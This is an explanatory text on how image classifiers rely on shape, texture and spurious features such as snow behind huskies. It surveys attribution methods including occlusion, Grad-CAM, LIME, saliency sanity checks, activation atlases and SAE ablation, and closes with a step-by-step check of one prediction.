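This network would classify by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, giving it a shape bias of 0. Yet it would still label every airplane correctly without the texture, so it relies only slightly on texture despite its total preference for it.

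Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by making the photographs grey. Twenty people saw the same pictures, each for a fifth of a second. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

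| | 9 pieces | 36 pieces | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was broken up. The other ResNet-50 kept 62% when local shape was broken up. The two have the same design, so the difference must come from how they were trained. Newer training doesn't always have this effect, as EfficientNet shows. CLIP came closest to people in every column except the last, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

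The pattern also held in a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Shuffling images in 36 pieces reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. Shuffling had unusually little effect on corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, as might be expected from their distinctive repeating patterns.

These results are more compatible with the older view than the paper's title suggests. With nine pieces, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy even though the object's outline was gone. A network that worked like a BagNet would do the same, as long as its local features fitted inside the pieces. GoogLeNet's car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, shows that a convolutional network can learn an arrangement of parts, but not that the network would fail without that arrangement.

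The 80% and the 28% are also hard to compare, because Burgert and colleagues did not weaken the two cues equally. By their measurements, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while cutting the photograph into 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered the network's performance much more. They report similar patterns with a second method for each cue, which partly eases this concern. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces that no natural photograph has. Some newer training methods hide or mix parts of the training images, which may simply have made the newer networks better at handling this kind of damage.

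The comparison between people and the standard ResNet-50 is safer, since both saw the same pictures. If anything, the choice of photographs favoured the network, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with especially high confidence. When the pictures were cut into 36 pieces, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the network kept 28%. This suggests that the network depended much more on unbroken local shape, or coped much worse with the cuts.

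Kim and colleagues tried to fix the preference test instead. They made separate pictures of shapes and textures, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A network's score is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right class among all its classes, so ranking it second scores 1/2. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

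A result this close to one half is not very informative, because Kim and colleagues chose the classes and pictures so that shapes and textures would be about equally easy to recognise. A different choice could shift the balance. Their results do show that a ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be better at recognising both shapes and textures.

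The answer also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and medical images and repeated their tests. Smoothing the texture hurt performance far more on the aerial images, where a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline. Removing the colour caused a large drop in performance on most of the medical collections, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey.

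## How can you find out what a particular confident prediction rested on?

The tests in the last section describe how a classifier behaves on average. A network that usually recognises dogs by their shape may still label one husky by the snow around it. To check a single prediction, most people start with an attribution map, a heatmap that scores parts of the image by their estimated influence on the network's output.

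### Covering parts of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus made such maps by occlusion. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If f is the score and x the photograph, the map's value at position p is

drop(p) = f(x) − f(x with the square at p)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face with a square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the label to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the score depended most on the wheel. The feature that the most active channel responds to may therefore not be the one the prediction relied on most.

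Suppose we divide the toy classifier's husky photograph into nine squares. Each square adds the amount shown to the husky logit, for a total of 6, and the other logits stay at 2 and 0.5. The percentage is the confidence in "Siberian husky" with that square covered.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sky, 0: 98% | Sky, 0: 98% | Sky, 0: 98% |
| Middle | Snow, 0.5: 96% | Dog's head, 1: 94% | Snow, 0.5: 96% |
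| Bottom | Snow, 1.5: 91% | Dog's body, 0.5: 96% | Snow, 2: 86% |

Covering a snow square lowers the husky score the most, but no single covered square changes the label. With both dog squares covered, the husky score is still 91%. Covering all four snow squares lowers it to 33%, and the label changes to "Eskimo dog" at 55%.

A grey square, like any mask, can itself change the prediction. For vision transformers, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* instead deletes one patch at a time and checks whether the patches that affect the prediction lie on the object. It found that the way networks were trained strongly affected how much they relied on spurious features, even when they had the same design.

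### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

Occlusion requires running the network once for every position of the square. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient instead, which takes one backward pass. Their map shows how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the class's logit.

This can differ greatly from what the pixel contributed. Suppose snow adds 5 × min(s, 1) to the husky logit, where s is the amount of snow, and this photograph has s = 2. A little more or less snow makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, yet removing all the snow would cost 5 points. A method called integrated gradients handles this case by fading the picture in from a blank baseline x₀:

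attribution = (x − x₀) × average of ∂z/∂x on the way from x₀ to x

In the example, the gradient is 5 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 2.5. Multiplying this average by the change in s, which is 2, gives 5, the right answer.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that the gradient of a probability is close to zero when the prediction is confident. The softmax causes this. At 98%, a small change in the logit changes the probability by only about 0.02 times as much, so gradient maps of confident predictions should use the logit rather than the probability.

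Pixel gradients also tend to look speckled. To reduce this, SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name, works with the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It first gives each channel k a weight, the average gradient of the class's logit y over the channel's Z positions. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position:

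αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over i, j of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( sum over k of αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the channel's activation at row i and column j. Suppose a fur channel has weight 0.5, a snow channel 1.5 and a grass channel −1. A position where only the fur channel is active, with activation 4, gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. One where only the snow channel is active, with activation 3, gets 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. One where only the grass channel is active, with activation 2, would get −1 × 2 = −2. The ReLU changes this to 0, so the map shows only evidence for the class.

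For a photograph with a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", while guided backpropagation gave nearly identical ones. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computing. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, with 14 × 14 positions in AlexNet and VGG. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

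When Grad-CAM is applied to GoogLeNet's last module, the map's 49 values before the ReLU add up exactly to the logit minus the bias, because the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages plus that bias. But each position in the module can respond to any part of the photograph, since its receptive field is 715 pixels wide. If a dog is in the middle of the picture, snow at the edge can raise an activation there, and the map would then highlight the dog.

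### LIME and the husky in the snow

Covering one part of an image at a time misses evidence that appears in two places. Suppose the husky logit is 6 if the snow on the left or the snow on the right is visible, and 2 if neither is. Covering either patch alone leaves the logit at 6, so an occlusion map would leave both patches blank.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, covers several places at once. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the classifier on each version. Then it fits a simple weighted sum g, with one weight per visible patch, by minimising

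sum over versions v of π(v) · (f(v) − g(v))²

The factor π(v) makes versions that resemble the original count more. For the two patches of snow, the four possible versions have logits of 6, 6, 6 and 2. If all four counted equally, LIME would give each patch a weight of 2, revealing the effect of the snow that occlusion missed.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but in 2016 it took about ten minutes per photograph with Google's Inception network. It also can't find a cause that isn't confined to particular patches, such as an overall color tint. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro".

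In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on activations from an early layer of an Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They built the bad classifier on purpose, to see whether anyone would notice, though people sometimes retell the experiment as the accidental discovery of a flaw.

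Researchers showed ten predictions from a classifier that labels photos "wolf" or "husky" to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
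| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the change may come from thinking about the same ten pictures twice. The task was also very easy. The classifier had a single flaw with a cause anyone could see, and nearly half the students had thought of that cause without help.

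### Do the maps depend on the network?

A map that neatly outlines a bird looks convincing even if it has little to do with the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of an Inception v3 with random numbers, one block at a time from the logits down to the first layer, and made new maps at every stage.

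Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. In the integrated gradients map, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained, so a viewer could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

They also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

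Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. They use a network with one convolutional layer to show why edges appear in the maps. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same throughout a smooth area but changes at an edge, so the map traces outlines even if the filter is random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the pictures used. It used pictures containing two items, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the item that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those for a network with random weights. If a photograph has only one prominent object, good and bad maps both tend to highlight it. I would not conclude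 that guided backpropagation is reliable, because passing either version of the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it is correct.

### Do the maps reveal a feature that nobody suspects?

The husky experiment suggests that people can use maps to find spurious features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using networks in which they had planted flaws. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network could learn to estimate bone age from the tag. In others, they used stripes or a blurred background.

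To confirm without a map that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added the tag to X-rays that the network had put in other classes, and measured the share that it now labeled "pre-puberty". They called the network spurious if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for all the planted features.

They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag.

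| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on a tagged X-ray, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged X-ray, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps highlight the tag when it is in the picture. But the figures in the middle row are nearly as high, although the normal network ignores the tag, so a bright spot on a tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. The low figures in the bottom row mean that the two networks' maps differed on untagged X-rays, except with guided backpropagation. In practice, though, somebody checking a network rarely has a version without the flaw to compare it with. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked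 reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the spurious network, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned about spurious features. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names in advance.

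*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features. The two experiments with people are easier to reconcile, because Ribeiro and colleagues' students saw snow in the pictures and two mistakes that pointed to it, while a hospital tag is easy to overlook unless someone has mentioned it.

### What newer evaluations add

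Birchfield planted a marker in training images to give a network a shortcut. On test images with the marker, gradient maps peaked at the marker 96% of the time and Grad-CAM maps 100%. On images without it, Grad-CAM maps still peaked where the marker would have been 92% of the time, compared with 56% for gradient maps. Birchfield counts this in favour of Grad-CAM, which is odd because the map would highlight a spot where a viewer sees nothing notable. The network's accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it, which shows the shortcut more clearly than either map.

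*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to associate sheep with a red patch the researchers had planted in training images. It often labelled sheep without the patch "cow". Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause of the error, because a heatmap cannot mark a patch that is missing from the photograph. The researchers exposed the network's reliance on the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

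A shortcut may appear in different places or in only a few images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore combines saliency maps from many photographs into a table that shows how much each kind of region, such as sky or grass, matters to the classifier overall.

False alarms are also a problem. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps highlight what stands out in an image, whether or not it helps to predict the label. It discusses a well-known case from 2019 in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark did accompany the class, but on this view the map might have highlighted it even if it had not.

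*HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 vision transformer designs and found that no existing method was reliable on every family of transformer. One popular score for how faithfully a map reflects the network did no better than noise.

Even a perfect map would show only where the evidence is. If the map highlights the dog's back, the network may have responded to the fur, its colour, the outline or the harness.

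### Adding the "what"

Methods that look inside the layers can suggest which of these it was. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) draws a map of everything a layer of GoogLeNet commonly responds to. It takes a million photographs and records the layer's activations at one random position in each. A program arranges these lists of activations on a flat surface with similar ones close together, divides the surface into a grid and averages the lists in each cell. Feature visualisation then turns each average into a small picture. Each cell also gets a score for every class, an estimate of how much its activations h raise that class's logit:

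h · ∂zₖ/∂h

You can compare two classes by plotting each cell according to the difference between its scores for them. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the cells that scored higher for the shark looked like a baseball. The researchers guessed that the same detector responds to red stitching on a white ball and to white teeth in a pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label changed to "baseball".

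They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The label changed to the intended class about two times in five, or one in two if they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also pasted in patches of random noise, to check that the label wasn't changing just because a patch covered the original evidence. The atlas led them to patches that nobody had known to look for, which most attribution maps have not done. But many comparisons gave no working patch, and the study covered only one network. The baseball example also shows only what can produce the label "great white shark". To find out whether the label on a particular photograph of a shark depended on the teeth, one would have to edit the teeth in that photograph.

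You can instead edit inside the network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active directions, called features. You set a feature to zero, convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the network finish its calculation. Sharma did this for eight features of the aircraft classifier, including ones for landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows, using the 50 image patches that activated each feature most. For comparison, Sharma also blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was active. The table gives averages over the eight features.

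| Change | Drop in the correct logit | Drop in confidence (points) | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the most active patch | 0.478 | 1.8 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the most active one | 4.503 | 32.2 | 22% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches at random | 1.074 | 5.9 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the SAE feature at one position | 0.007 | under 0.1 | 0% |
| Suppress the SAE feature everywhere | 0.098 | under 0.1 | 0% |

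Blurring the region had a large effect, but suppressing the SAE feature had very little. This is partly because the network averages each channel over 49 positions, so a change at one position barely changes the average. The softmax then turns a small change in the logit into a very small change in confidence. In the toy classifier, lowering the husky logit by 0.1 would only reduce the confidence from 97.8% to 97.6%.

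According to Sharma, the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over many SAE features, so removing one leaves the rest. The blur removes all of them at once, along with anything else in that part of the picture. The random patches are a fairly weak control because some presumably show sky or runway, so the results do not establish that landing gear matters more than other parts of the aircraft. Still, someone who saw only the SAE feature's top-activating images might have concluded that the classifier identifies a Boeing 737 by its landing gear, even though suppressing that feature changed no labels.

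### Checking one prediction of 98%

Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph of a dog on snow "Siberian husky, 98%". The following check uses the maps to find features the classifier may have relied on, then tests them with edits to the photograph and with new photographs.

1. **State the expected feature.** Before making a map, write down what the label should rest on, here the dog's head and coat. Then list the rivals, such as the snow and the harness. The training photographs of huskies are a good place to look for them, and so are the top-activating images of the units that contributed most to the logit.
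2. **Inspect.** Record the logits as well as the confidence, and make an occlusion map and a Grad-CAM map. If they highlight the snow, it becomes the main suspect. If they highlight the dog, the snow is still a suspect, for the reasons above.
3. **Replace the rival.** Change the snow to grass and leave the dog alone. Try several backgrounds, because grass may raise the logits of other classes. As a control, put the dog on different snow. If that also lowers the score, the editing itself is doing some of the damage.
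4. **Remove the expected feature.** Go back to the original, take out the dog and fill the gap with snow.
5. **Test on photographs that separate the two.** Collect unedited photographs of huskies without snow, of snow without dogs, and of other breeds on snow.

Steps 3 and 4 have four possible outcomes, where "high" means that the husky logit stays close to its original value.

| Dog without snow | Snow without dog | What it would show |
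|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The prediction relied on the dog |
| Low | High | The prediction relied on the snow |
| High | High | Either is enough, so an empty snowfield may also get the label |
| Low | Low | The network needed both, perhaps through a unit that responds to dogs on snow |

In the nine-square example, the husky logit is 1.5 for the dog without the snow and 4.5 for the snow without the dog. These values are closest to the second row. The classifier would still output "Siberian husky, 91%" for a picture with no dog in it.

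The photographs in step 5 show whether the same thing happens without editing. If most of the empty snowfields get the label "Siberian husky", the classifier has the same fault as those that label empty feeders as hummingbirds. If it failed on the edited picture but labels huskies on grass correctly and snowfields as something else, either the edit was clumsy or this photograph was unusual, perhaps because the dog was small or partly hidden. More edits of similar photographs could show which.

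If the classifier also labels other breeds on snow as huskies, it may be detecting a dog and using the snow to choose the breed. A photograph of an empty snowfield would not reveal this. Even if the classifier passes every test with snow, it may still rely on the harness. Huskies photographed on grass may well be wearing one, so the harness needs to be tested separately, with its own edited images and photographs.
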